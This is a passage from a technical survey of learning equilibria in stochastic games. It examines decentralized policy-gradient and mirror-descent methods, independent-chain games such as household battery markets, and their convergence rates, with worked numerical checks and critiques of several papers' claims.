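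The constants are very large because the penalty must outweigh the fastest possible change in the gradients. For two players with γ = 0.9 and rewards, parameters and policy gradients all of size about 1, the penalty coefficient must exceed 4,000, so the parameters barely move in each round. Even if only the smaller of the bound's two terms is counted, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 per step then takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ rounds.

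When the players do not know their gradients, they estimate them from batches of sampled runs, each cut off after a fixed number of steps. The estimator resembles REINFORCE but credits each reward only to the actions that came before it. The weights become k^(1/4), and the players approach equilibrium in the same averaged sense, but now in probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the error bound contains terms of order K^(−1/6) for K rounds and B^(−1/8) for batches of B runs. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about ε^(−6) rounds and batches of about ε^(−8) runs. Every step within a round needs new batches, so the total is on the order of ε^(−20) runs, which is too many for practical use.

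Chen and Li describe their method as completely decentralized because players do not have to negotiate learning rates, as they do in the zero-sum method of Daskalakis and colleagues. Players see only the state and their own rewards. But they all still follow the same schedule of rounds, use the same penalty and need a bound on how fast the joint gradient can change. This bound depends on the number of players and the size of their rewards.

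### Strongly monotone games

Monotonicity has given stronger results in one-shot games with continuous actions. *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) notes that no-regret learners can cycle in such games even with perfect gradients, and studies how monotonicity prevents this when players see only their own payoffs. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2025) gives last-iterate convergence rates of T^(−1/4) in monotone games and T^(−1/2) in strongly monotone games under the same kind of feedback.

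Felix Höfer and Mete Soner extended this line of work to stochastic games in 2026. Martucci and colleagues report that their learners converge with probability 1 in strongly monotone general-sum games with continuous actions. Each player sees only the public state and its own realized rewards. This guarantee covers the policies that players hold late in learning, unlike Chen and Li's weighted guarantee. But convergence with probability 1 does not by itself limit how long learning takes. The rates for one-shot games do not automatically carry over either, because in a stochastic game a player's action also changes the states that everyone will face.

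Strong monotonicity fails in matrix games. A player's payoff there is linear in its own action probabilities, so changing them alone leaves its gradient the same and makes the left side of the monotonicity condition zero. In the effort game, actions are continuous and each boat's payoff curves downward in its own effort, which pushes its effort back toward equilibrium.

### Linear-quadratic games

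In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, possibly with added noise, and every player's cost is quadratic. Engineers use these games to model several controllers acting on one system. A policy is usually a matrix that turns the state into an action. Policy gradient methods work well on this problem when there is only one controller.

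*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar et al., 2019) shows that when several players control the same system, policy-gradient learners can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium even if they start near it. In the games it covers, every point where all the gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so the players cannot get stuck anywhere else. Mazumdar and colleagues give conditions under which gradient learners still avoid the equilibrium, and they easily generated many games that meet these conditions. In simulations of these games, the players settled into cycles, and even the average of their policies over a cycle was not an equilibrium.

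Learners can move away from an equilibrium even when they start close to it. Suppose two players in a one-shot game choose x and y and earn −x²/2 + 2xy and −y²/2 + 2xy. If either plays 0, the other's best choice is also 0, so x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. But at x = y = 0.1, both gradients are +0.1, so gradient steps move the players further from it. Each player's own quadratic term contributes −0.1 to its gradient, while the interaction term contributes +0.2. In games with more dimensions, similar interactions can produce cycles.

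In *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium…* (2021), Ben Hambly, Renyuan Xu and Huining Yang study linear-quadratic games with a fixed number of steps and random disturbances to the state. They prove that the natural policy gradient converges to the Nash equilibrium from any starting point if there is enough noise, and the amount required depends on the game's parameters. In their experiments, adding noise led to convergence even in cases where the method could fail without it.

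The two results are compatible because they assume different horizons, noise and update rules. Potentials do not resolve the question either. According to Martucci and colleagues, Sara Hosseinirad and colleagues (2026) found that few linear-quadratic games have a potential when every player responds to the full state, but more do when the players have separate dynamics and information.

### Checking the conditions before play

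As with potentials, independent learners lack the information to verify any of these conditions. A designer who knows the game can do more.

The designer can easily test whether a given deterministic profile is a strict equilibrium. For each player, the designer fixes the other players' policies, solves that player's decision process, and checks that every other action is worse. Finding a candidate is harder because there can be so many profiles. Five players with two actions in each of ten states have 2⁵⁰ deterministic profiles, about 10¹⁵.

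Global variational stability is easier to refute than to confirm, because two strict equilibria rule it out but a proof has to cover every profile. Monotonicity, by contrast, can be tested without knowing an equilibrium. In the effort game, the derivatives of the gradients are constant, so checking one small matrix is enough. In most stochastic games, these derivatives vary with the policies, because the policies determine which states occur.

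The noise condition for linear-quadratic games is the most practical of these because it is an explicit inequality in the system's parameters. An engineer with a good model could check it in advance. The engineer could also calculate how the gradients change around a known equilibrium to test for the instability that Mazumdar and colleagues describe.

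## Players who each control a separate chain, learning in episodes

Potentials and stable equilibria both restrict how the players' rewards relate to each other. Restricting the transitions while leaving the rewards unrestricted can also make a stochastic game easier. Suppose the two boats fished separate ponds and sold their catch in the same market. Each boat would deplete only its own pond, but a large catch by either would lower the price for both.

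In a game with separate chains, every player has its own state, and its next state depends only on its own current state and action. The joint kernel is then a product:

P(s′|s, a) = P₁(s′₁|s₁, a₁) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ|sₙ, aₙ)

Each player's reward can still depend on the states and actions of everyone. Players see only their own states, actions and rewards.

Qin and Etesami's main example is a group of households on one electricity grid. Each household produces power with a solar panel or wind turbine and stores it in a battery with capacity C. If it starts the day with s units, consumes a units and produces g units, it starts the next day with min{C, g + max(s − a, 0)}. It buys any shortfall, max(a − s, 0), from the utility company at a price that depends on how much all the households buy. Its reward is the value of the power it consumes minus its bill.

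The chains are separate only if the households' weather is independent, which Qin and Etesami consider likely when the households are far apart. Neighbors under the same clouds would have good and bad harvests together, so the joint kernel would no longer be a product. In Qin and Etesami's second example, transmitters with queues of packets share one radio channel. These chains are separate only if packets leave the queue whether or not they get through, because otherwise interference from other transmitters would lengthen the queue.

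### From policies to shares of time

In a small version of the energy game, two households each have a battery that is either full or empty. A household with a full battery either uses the charge and earns 1, or goes without power and earns 0. A household with an empty battery has to buy power, and earns 0.5 if it is the only buyer or 0 if both buy. A saved charge is still there the next day. A battery that was used or already empty is full the next day with probability 1/2.

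If a household uses a full battery with probability x, the battery is full on a share 1/(1 + x) of all days. The household's occupancy measure lists the share of days it spends on each state-action pair. Let u be the share of days on which it uses its battery. The battery becomes empty as often as it stops being empty, so the share of days with an empty battery is also u, and the household saves on the remaining 1 − 2u. Every policy corresponds to some u between 0 and 1/2.

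Now let u₁ and u₂ be the two households' shares. Household 1 earns 1 on a share u₁ of days and buys power on another share u₁. On a share u₂ of those buying days, the other household buys too. Household 1's average reward is therefore

u₁ + 0.5 × (1 − u₂) × u₁,

which is linear in u₁. As a function of the policy x it would be a curve, because u = x/(1 + x).

Etesami (2022), in *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains*, derives this form for any number of players. Suppose the players' states are statistically independent at some time t. Each player chooses its action from its own state alone, and each next state depends only on that player's state and action, so the states are independent at time t + 1 as well. They are independent at the start, since the starting state is fixed, and so they remain independent at every later time.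 In the long run, the share of time that the players jointly spend on the pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) is the product of their separate shares ρ₁(s₁, a₁) × … × ρₙ(sₙ, aₙ). Player i's average reward is then

Vᵢ = Σ ρᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) × vᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

summed over the player's own pairs. Here vᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for a pair, averaged over what the other players do. It depends on their occupancy measures but not on player i's, so player i's payoff is linear in its own occupancy measure.

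A player's possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. The shares must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and the player must enter each state as often as it leaves it. To turn an occupancy measure back into a policy, the player divides the share of each state-action pair by the share of its state. For example, suppose a household always saves for half of a long run and always uses its battery for the other half. Overall, u = 1/4 and the battery is full on 3/4 of days. A stationary policy with the same shares uses a full battery with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Averaging the two policies directly would give a probability of 1/2 and the wrong shares.

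In this one-shot game, which Etesami calls the virtual game, each player picks a point in its polytope and receives the payoff above. Each player's payoff is linear in its own choice and the polytopes are convex, so a Nash equilibrium exists by a theorem of J. B. Rosen.

This equilibrium is a little weaker than it sounds, because a household's policy in the virtual game can depend only on its own current state. A household that remembered past prices could infer from a high price that the other household's battery had been empty, and so was more likely to be empty again the next day. It might gain from using this information. Etesami's October 2026 paper explicitly limits all its statements about equilibrium to policies that depend only on a player's own current state.

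### Learning with known kernels

In Etesami's 2022 paper, each player knows its own kernel and can compute its polytope in advance. It only has to learn the average rewards vᵢ, which change whenever the other players change their policies. Learning proceeds in batches:

1. All players keep their policies fixed for a warm-up period of d steps.
2. Each player then continues until it has visited all its states. On the first visit to each state, it records its reward divided by the probability of the action it took.
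3. When the last player has finished, each player adds its record to a running total. It then picks the occupancy measure that earns the most against this total, minus a penalty that discourages extreme choices.

Dividing by the action's probability corrects for the player trying only one action per state. The estimate also relies on the chains being separate. The time at which a player first reaches a state depends only on its own chain, so it carries no information about the other players. Their states at that time are distributed almost as in the long run, with an error of at most e^(−d/τ), where τ measures how long the starting states keep affecting the chains. If the players shared a state, a player might reach some states mainly after certain moves by the others, which would bias its records.

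Whatever the rewards are, the averaged gap falls below ε with high probability after slightly more than order 1/(εδ)² batches. The exploration floor δ is the minimum share of time a player must spend on each state-action pair. The bound also grows as the inverse square of the allowed failure probability.

Etesami's estimate of the expected batch length, about τ times the number of states up to logarithms, is too low. The length also depends on how rarely a player may visit a state, and therefore on δ. For example, the effect of a household battery's starting state at least halves every day under every policy, but a household that uses a full battery only 1% of the time must wait 200 days on average for it to become empty.

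A second version of the method uses the KL divergence as its penalty and needs only slightly more than 1/ε² batches, with no factor of δ. Its guarantee holds on average over runs, against deviations chosen before the run begins. But it has no exploration floor, so a player can end up visiting a state very rarely, which makes the batches extremely long.

### Learning the kernel at the same time

A player that does not know its kernel cannot compute its polytope. Qin and Etesami's players therefore work with a larger table q(s, a, s′), which gives the share of time spent on each combination of state, action and next state. The table describes a policy and also a kernel, since dividing q(s, a, s′) by the total share of (s, a) gives the probability of moving to s′. Each player searches for a good table among those whose kernel is consistent with the player's data.

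Each episode has the same steps:

1. Every player keeps its policy fixed. It counts its visits N(s, a) to each pair and the number of times M(s, a, s′) that each next state followed.
2. After a warm-up, it records the first reward that it receives at each of its state-action pairs.
3. When every player has visited all of its own pairs, a signal ends the episode.
4. Each player updates its confidence set, the set of kernels that it still considers possible.
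5. It updates its table q by mirror descent and reads its next policy off the new table.

**The confidence set.** The natural estimate of a transition probability is M/N. Suppose a household has used a full battery 100 times and found it full the next day 47 times, so its estimate is 0.47. The confidence set contains all kernels whose probabilities lie within a certain radius of the estimates:

radius = √( ln(nK|A||S|²/γ) / (2N) )

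Here K is the planned number of episodes, γ the allowed failure probability, and |S| and |A| the numbers of the player's states and actions. With two households, two states, two actions, K = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 15.0 and the radius is √(15.0/200) ≈ 0.27. The household therefore keeps every kernel that puts this probability between 0.20 and 0.74. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be about 0.37 to 0.57, but this one is wider because it has to hold for all players, pairs and episodes at once. After 10,000 visits, the radius falls to 0.027. (The theorem itself states a radius larger by a factor of √2, while the proof uses this one.)

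After each episode, the player keeps only the kernels that are in both the old set and the new one, so the set never grows. With probability at least 1 − γ, every player's true kernel stays in that player's set throughout.

The player considers only tables in a shrunk polytope, where every state-action pair has a share of at least δ. It therefore chooses every action with probability at least δ in every state. But the player calculates the shares from a kernel in its confidence set, so its true share of a pair can be below δ while its estimates are still poor.

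Each episode lasts until the players have tried every state-action pair, so they do not need to divide rewards by small probabilities. All entries of the reward estimate R lie between 0 and 1, and the number of episodes does not depend on δ. However, episodes last longer than the batches of the known-kernel method, which end after a visit to every state.

**The update.** With a quadratic distance penalty, the new table is the one that maximizes

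η × ⟨q, R⟩ − ½‖q − q_old‖²

over all tables in the shrunk polytope whose kernel is in the confidence set. Here ⟨q, R⟩ is the estimated reward of table q. In other words, the player adds η × R to its old table and moves to the nearest allowed table.

The arithmetic is shorter if the household knows its kernel and only has to choose u. Suppose u = 1/4, so its shares for using, saving and buying are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and it recorded rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 in the last episode. With η = 0.1, the step gives (0.35, 0.5, 0.30), which is not a valid set of shares. The nearest one of the form (u, 1 − 2u, u) has u = 0.275. The household now uses a full battery with probability 0.275/0.725 ≈ 0.38, up from 0.33.

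Qin and Etesami describe the signal as the only coordination the players need. The players could instead agree on a fixed episode length, but that would add another error term to the bound. Either way, they must all know n, K and τ, because the radius depends on n and K, and the warm-up length depends on K and τ. For the two households with K = 10,000, the formula gives a warm-up of about four days.

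### The theorem and its three errors

Besides independence, the theorem assumes two things about the chains. The first is fast mixing, which means that each step multiplies the difference between any two distributions over a player's states by at most e^(−1/τ), whatever policy the player uses. For the households, this factor is 1/2.

The second assumption is reachability. For any two of a player's states s and s′, the sum of P(s′|s, a) over the player's actions must exceed some constant α. Every state must therefore be reachable from every other in a single step, under at least one action. The small batteries satisfy this for any α below 1/2. A battery with many levels satisfies it only if one day's harvest can fill it from empty, which may not be true of the households that motivate the paper. However, the assumption affects only how long the episodes are, not how many the players need.

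Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2γ, the averaged gap after K episodes is at most of order

( Σᵢ |Sᵢ| √ln(nK|Aᵢ||Sᵢ|²/γ) / (1 − e^(−1/τ)) + Σᵢ |Aᵢ||Sᵢ|² ) / √K.

Reducing the averaged gap to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. The rewards can be any value between 0 and 1.

The proof splits each player's regret into three parts, one of which comes from not knowing the kernel. Suppose a household always uses its battery and believes that a used battery refills with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.5. It expects a full battery on 56% of days but finds one on only 50%. In general, the error in a player's shares is at most 2|S|/(1 − e^(−1/τ)) times the confidence radius, which is 8 times the radius for a household. Every episode adds at least one visit to each pair, so after k episodes the radius is at most of order 1/√k. Averaged over K episodes,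 this part of the regret is of order 1/√K.

Mirror descent itself would add regret even if the player knew its kernel and measured its rewards perfectly. Small steps keep the player near its starting point for too long, and large steps make it overreact to the latest episode. A step size proportional to 1/√K balances these effects and makes this regret also of order 1/√K. This regret grows with |A||S|², the number of entries in the table. The proof compares the player's tables with the best fixed table for the true kernel, so it holds only if the true kernel stays in the confidence set.

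The third part is sampling error. A single reward per pair is a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out at rate 1/√K. The sample can also be biased, by at most order e^(−d/τ), because the other players' chains may not have settled when the player takes it. Because the warm-up d grows with log K, this bias stays at or below order 1/√K.

The size of the joint state space does not appear in the bound. Fifty households with eight battery levels each have 8⁵⁰ joint states, about 10⁴⁵, but each household only has to learn about its own eight. The sums over players appear because the averaged gap adds up everyone's gains. Each player's regret bound depends on the number of players only through a logarithm.

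### From episodes to steps

An episode lasts until the slowest player has visited all of its state-action pairs. Under the reachability assumption, a player moves to any given state with probability at least αδ at every step, and then takes any given action with probability at least δ. Qin and Etesami conclude that the expected length of an episode is at most order |S|/(αδ²), up to logarithmic factors.

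The floor δ must shrink with ε because it prevents players from using their best policies. The theorem rules out gains only from deviations that respect the floor, so the loss from the floor must also be small. Qin and Etesami rely on a result from the 2022 paper that some small enough δ always exists. The proof of that result gives no formula for δ, and it has each player choose δ using their own kernel, which the players now do not know.

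Let c be the largest number for which some occupancy measure gives every state-action pair a share of at least c. Replacing a fraction δ/c of any occupancy measure with this one gives every pair a share of at least δ. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the replacement lowers the payoff by at most δ/c, so setting δ = cε keeps the loss to at most ε. A player who chooses actions uniformly at random spends at least α/|A| of its time in each state, so c is at least α/|A|². A player who knows α can therefore set the floor δ without knowing its transition kernel.

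For the households c = 1/3, so δ = ε/3 is small enough. A much larger floor would be too large, because if the other household always uses its battery, the best reply is to do the same, and a household forced to save on a share δ of days loses about 0.6δ. So in general δ has to shrink in proportion to ε.

This changes the exponent. The players need about 1/ε² episodes of up to about 1/δ² steps each, and with δ proportional to ε the total is on the order of

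1/ε² × 1/ε² = 1/ε⁴ steps.

The averaged gap thus falls with the number of steps T as T^(−1/4) rather than T^(−1/2). For the two households at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formulas give about 37,000 episodes of up to 3,600 days each, or up to roughly 130 million days in total, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The bound on episode length is probably too high. Once a player's kernel estimates are accurate, the true share of steps it spends in each pair is close to δ or higher. In a chain that mixes quickly, a pair with a share of δ comes up about once every 1/δ steps. With δ = 1/30, the longest average wait for a battery to run empty is 58 days, far less than 3,600. If all episodes were this short, the total would be on the order of 1/ε³ steps. But Qin and Etesami do not prove the shorter length, and early in the run the true shares can be well below δ.

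### What the averaged gap certifies

Qin and Etesami's title implies that players learn Nash equilibrium policies, but the abstract is more careful. For arbitrary rewards, they claim to approach the ε-Nash equilibria only in "a weaker distance", by which they mean the averaged gap. This accurately describes the quantity they bound, but the word "distance" can mislead. A distance of zero from a set normally means that a point is in the set or on its edge, whereas the averaged gap can be zero or negative even when the players never come close to an equilibrium.

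A game devised by Lloyd Shapley shows this. Two players each pick a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match. Player 2 earns 1 if its number is the next one after player 1's, where 1 follows 3. All other rewards are 0. Suppose the players repeat these eight rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
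| Player 2 picks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Who earns 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each player wins half of the eight rounds. Player 1's best fixed number would have won three, and player 2's best would have won four, so neither player has any regret and the averaged gap is −1/8. Yet in every round the losing player could have gained 1 by picking a different number, so the Nash gap is 1 at every profile they play. In the Chicken cycle from the first section, by contrast, most rounds were equilibria. The players' average strategies are not an equilibrium either. If each player draws independently from its own average strategy, player 2 wins 34% of the time but could win 50% by always picking 2.

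Each player has only one state here, so the game meets all the theorem's assumptions. The exploration floor rules out an exact copy of this cycle, but the bound allows a run that stays close to it, with each round lasting much longer.

The theorem cannot be strengthened to guarantee a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for all rewards, because games with separate chains include all matrix games and so inherit their PPAD-hardness, as Etesami proved in 2022. Separate chains remove only the difficulty that comes from a shared, changing state.

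The guarantee is best understood as applying to coarse correlated equilibrium, which is how Etesami's October 2026 paper presents the same kind of bound. If all players draw the same past episode at random and each plays the policy they used in it, no player can gain more than ε on average by committing in advance to one fixed stationary policy. As in the Chicken example, all players must use the same draw.

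Qin and Etesami also state that their work adds a class of games with polynomial-time algorithms for finding ε-Nash equilibria "under some mild assumptions", but neither of their two theorems shows this. The polynomial bound applies only to the averaged gap. The other theorem proves convergence to an ε-Nash equilibrium, but it gives no rate and assumes that a unique equilibrium is variationally stable over the whole policy space.

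Actual runs may do better than the bound guarantees. Etesami proves for the known-kernel method that if the players' occupancy measures converge, their limit is an ε-Nash equilibrium. In simulations of the energy market with eight battery levels, average rewards settled within about 2,000 batches, both with two households and with five. But the plots don't show how much a household could have gained by deviating. The step size also fell in proportion to one over the number of batches, which would have slowed the players' learning in any case.

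### Rewards for which the averaged gap is enough

In some games, a small averaged gap does lead to a Nash equilibrium. Etesami's condition, social concavity, requires that some positively weighted sum of the players' payoffs be concave in everyone's occupancy measures, and that each player's payoff be convex in the occupancy measures of the others.

Suppose each player averages its occupancy measures over the run. By the first part, the weighted total payoff at the averaged profile is at least its average during the run. By the second part, a player who deviates earns no more against the others' averages than it would have earned on average against their actual play. The players' gains from deviating at the averaged profile, summed with the same weights, are therefore at most the averaged gap. The averaged profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium after slightly more than order 1/(εδ)² batches, which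 is a polynomial bound.

Players must average their shares of time rather than their policies. For the household that switched halfway, this meant using a full battery with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Two-player zero-sum games with separate chains are socially concave, because the payoffs sum to zero and each is linear in the opponent's occupancy measure. Etesami also claims this property for games with any number of players whose rewards have a constant weighted sum, after replacing every share by its logarithm. This cannot be right in general, because three-player zero-sum games are as hard as two-player general-sum games. The argument fails because averaging the logarithms of valid shares may not give the logarithms of valid shares. For example, averaging the logarithms of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and converting back gives (0.3, 0.3), which sums to 0.6 instead of 1.

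For the zero-sum case, Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give a faster method that also copes with unknown kernels. Episodes have a fixed length of H steps and always start from the same state. Before each episode, each player sees the policy that its opponent used in the previous one. It then updates its own policy in three steps:

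1. It estimates both players' kernels and the reward for every combination of states and actions. It adds a bonus to combinations that it has rarely seen, so that they look attractive.
2. It estimates how likely the opponent was to be in each state under the policy it has just seen.
3. It shifts probability towards actions that would have done well against that policy, using a multiplicative update.

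Each player's total regret over K episodes grows only as √K, even if the opponent plays to exploit it. If both players use the method in a zero-sum game, then after on the order of 1/ε² episodes they have an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player independently draws one of its past policies and keeps it for a whole episode. Episode length does not depend on ε, so the number of steps is also on the order of 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for Qin and Etesami.

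The method avoids the extra factor because the bonus replaces the exploration floor, so players don't have to wait for rare pairs to come up. Restarting every episode from the same state also makes the mixing assumption unnecessary. But the players need much more information. Qiu and colleagues assume an oracle that reveals the opponent's last policy, and both players see each other's states and actions, so they are not independent learners. Each player also has to learn a reward for every joint combination of states and actions, which adds a term proportional to √(|S₁||S₂||A||B|) to the regret, where A and B are the two players' action sets. With two households that each have eight battery levels and eight consumption levels, each household must learn 4,096 rewards, while a household in Qin and Etesami's method records only 64 per episode.

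## Separate chains learned from one continuing run

In Qin and Etesami's method, no player changes policy until every player has tried all of its own state-action pairs, and a shared signal marks that moment. Etesami's October 2026 paper removes both the waiting and the signal. Each player updates its policy after every step of a single run that never restarts, and still sees only its own states, actions and rewards.

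### Why the samples never match the policy

Average reward depends on the long-run share of time each chain spends in each state. The chains approach these shares only if the policies stay fixed for a while, so they never settle if the policies change at every step.

Suppose household 2 has always used its battery when full and now switches to always saving the charge. Its battery used to be full on half of all days and will eventually be full every day. One day after the switch, it is full with probability 0.75, and a day later with probability 0.875. If household 1 buys power, it earns 0.25 on average against the old policy and 0.5 against the new one, but on the day after the switch it earns 0.375, which is typical of neither policy. In a continuing run, household 2 changes its policy slightly every day, so household 1's rewards always lag behind household 2's current policy.

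Two other things complicate the analysis. Successive samples are correlated because a battery's charge today affects its charge tomorrow. Each player is also still learning its own transition kernel, so it may misestimate how often its current policy visits each state.

### One reward and one update per step

As in the episodic method, each player keeps a table q(s, a, s′) of shares of time and a confidence set of possible kernels. At every step, it does the following:

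1. It reads its policy off the table and draws an action for its current state.
2. It receives one reward and divides it by the share of time that the table gives to the current state-action pair. The result is its reward estimate for that pair, and its estimate for every other pair is zero.
3. It adds the observed transition to its counts.
4. It refreshes its confidence set if its count for the current pair has just reached a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).
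5. It adds η times the estimate to its table and moves to the nearest allowed table, for a step size η.

As before, an allowed table respects the exploration floor δ and implies a kernel in the confidence set.

The division in step 2 makes up for the zeros. Suppose a household buys power on a quarter of days and earns 0.5 each time. Its estimate for buying is 0.5/0.25 = 2 on those days and 0 on the others, which averages 0.5. The division also makes the estimates noisier. At δ = 0.05, a single reward of 1 can produce an estimate of 20.

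The update is again easiest to follow if the household knows its kernel. Its shares for using, saving and buying start at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and η = 0.01. After a day of buying, the step gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.27), and the nearest valid shares are about (0.253, 0.493, 0.253). The reward for buying has raised the probability that the household uses a full battery from 0.333 to 0.339, because it can buy only when the battery is empty.

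The player records every transition but rebuilds its confidence set only when a pair's visit count reaches a power of two. Between rebuilds, the radius is at most √2 times that of an up-to-date set. A pair that the player visits a million times causes only 20 rebuilds.

Refreshes must be rare because they can make the policy jump. While the set of allowed tables stays fixed, one update moves the table by at most η times the length of the reward estimate. When a refresh shrinks the set, the current table may fall outside it and have to move much further.

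The confidence set must also remain valid throughout a run of any length, which makes it wider. For two households with two states and two actions each, a 5% failure probability and a million days of play, its radius after 10,000 visits is about 0.087, compared with 0.027 under the episodic formula.

Each player uses its own counts to decide when to refresh, so the players need no signals. But they must all know the number of players and the largest numbers of states and actions that any player has, because the radius depends on them. The main theorem also has all players use the same step size, 1/√T, in a run of T steps. Etesami notes that players who don't know T in advance can divide the run into stretches that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on) and reduce the step size at the start of each.

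### Comparing the run with a frozen copy

The central argument in the proof is a delayed coupling. To analyze the reward at step t, Etesami imagines a second run that starts from the original run's states at step t − D, with all players keeping the policies they had at that step.

In the frozen copy, each player's chain runs under a fixed policy and independently of the others. Each step multiplies the chain's distance from its long-run shares by at most 1 − κ, for some κ above zero. After D steps, the joint distribution of states and actions is therefore within n(1 − κ)^D of the product of the n players' long-run shares. Even if the joint state space is enormous, the joint chain takes little longer to settle than a single player's chain.

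The real run stays close to the copy if the policies change slowly. If the random events in both runs are drawn together, so that a player moves to the same next state in both whenever possible, the runs can separate only because their policies differ. One update changes a player's policy in any state by at most 2Lη/δ², where L = √(S³A) for a player with S states and A actions. After k steps, the difference can be k times as large, and the chance of separating at that step grows with it. Adding these chances over D steps shows that a player's two runs separate with probability at most about D²Lη/δ².

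A longer delay gives the frozen copy more time to settle but also the real policies more time to drift away. Etesami chooses a delay D that grows with log(T)/κ. For two players with κ = 1/2, a failure probability of 5% and T = 1.7 × 10¹¹, D is 168 steps. The settling error is then negligible, and the drift error is proportional to η, and so to 1/√T up to logarithmic factors.

The drift argument breaks down in any window of D steps that contains a refresh, and the proof charges these windows the largest possible error. With two states and two actions per player, they account for only about 50,000 of the 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps. (Nobody can tell at the start of a window whether it will contain a refresh, yet the proof conditions on the past as if one could. Adding the chance of a refresh to each window's error appears to fix this at about the same cost.)

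To handle correlation between samples, Etesami also sorts the steps into D + 1 interleaved groups, so that any two steps in the same group are at least D + 1 steps apart. Within each group, the random parts of the estimates average out almost as independent noise would.

The player divides its rewards by its own shares, so these also need to be accurate. To show that they are, the proof cuts the run into blocks of 2H + 1 steps, where H is the longest expected cover time, the time a player takes to visit all of its own states under a fixed policy. A frozen copy visits every state within 2H steps with probability at least 1/2. If the real run separates from it with probability at most 1/4, the real player reaches any given state in a block with probability at least 1/4, and then takes any given action with probability at least δ. The number of visits to each state-action pair therefore grows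 in proportion to δt/H, and the confidence radius shrinks as √(H/(δt)), up to logarithmic factors.

### What the regret theorem covers

With probability at least 1 − γ, every player's average regret after T steps is at most

C₁/√T + C₂/T,

for any fixed stationary deviation that respects the floor. The second term soon becomes negligible. Leaving out logarithms and numerical factors,

C₁ = S√H / (κδ^(3/2)) + nS^(3/2)A^(1/2) / (κ²δ³),

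where S and A are now the largest numbers of states and actions of any one player.

The bound on the number of steps needed depends on the number of players, n, but not on the size of the joint state space. In the episodic method, each player's regret depended on n only through a logarithm. Here, every other player's policy drifts while the chains settle, and the resulting errors add up, so doubling the number of players can quadruple the number of steps needed.

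The regret compares policies, not the rewards that players collect during the run. Each profile's value is the average reward it would earn if the players kept it forever, even though they hold it for only one step.

The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, as in the episodic case, but the players' shared draw now picks a past step instead of a past episode. The error is the regret bound plus the loss from the exploration floor. Etesami suggests that this may be the best computationally achievable result with arbitrary rewards, given the PPAD-hardness result in Etesami's 2022 paper. The one-sample method in Etesami's September 2026 paper bounds Nash regret at a rate of T^(−2/15) plus fixed errors, but it relies on an approximate potential.

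### Putting numbers into the bound

The theorem applies only to runs of at least

T = 256 S³AH⁴ / δ⁴

steps. This condition makes the step size small enough to keep the separation probability in each block below 1/4.

Take players with two states and two actions who leave their current state with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, whatever they do. The longest expected wait to see the other state is four steps, so H = 4. At δ = 0.05, the minimum is

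256 × 8 × 2 × 256 / 0.00000625 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps,

or about 5,300 years at one step per second.

Even then, the bound is not yet informative. For two such players with κ = 1/2, C₁ is about 257,000 and √T is about 410,000, which gives an average regret of 0.63 before logarithms. The larger term of C₁ also includes a squared logarithm of about 6,600. With unspecified numerical factors set to 1, this raises the bound above 1, the maximum possible average regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound then falls to 0.1 only after about 4 × 10²¹ steps.

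As in the episodic method, higher accuracy requires the floor δ to shrink in proportion to ε. C₁ grows as 1/δ³, so reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²δ⁶) steps. With δ proportional to ε, the number of steps grows as ε^(−8), so halving the error takes 256 times as many steps.

These figures are calculated from an upper bound. The paper does not calculate them, and nobody has measured how long such players actually take to learn.

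The online method's T^(−1/2) rate and the episodic method's T^(−1/4) rate are not directly comparable, because the two methods treat the floor δ differently. If δ stays fixed, the bound on episode length does not grow with accuracy, so the episodic gap also falls as T^(−1/2) in steps. The online method's players need no signal, but its proven dependence on the floor is worse.

Part of that difference comes from the choice of step size η. The largest drift error is proportional to η/δ³, while the error from moving too slowly is 1/(ηT). Setting η to δ^(3/2)/√T balances them and reduces the factor of 1/δ³ in C₁ to 1/δ^(3/2). Etesami does not make this adjustment, but the same lemmas still apply because they only require η to be small enough. In the example, the adjustment makes η about 90 times smaller and reduces the minimum run from 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps to about 2 × 10⁷.

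The table leaves out constants and logarithms and treats H as fixed.

| Method | Steps for accuracy ε with floor δ | With δ proportional to ε | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a shared signal | ε^(−2)δ^(−2) | ε^(−4) | 10,000 |
| One update per step, η = 1/√T | ε^(−2)δ^(−6) | ε^(−8) | 100 million |
| One update per step, η = δ^(3/2)/√T | ε^(−2)δ^(−3) | ε^(−5) | 100,000 |

### Which chains qualify

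Etesami describes three applications: households with batteries, transmitters that share a channel, and robots that monitor an area together. Each robot controls its own position and battery, and its reward depends on travel costs, congestion and how well the team covers the area. The paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how far actual learning times fall below the bound.

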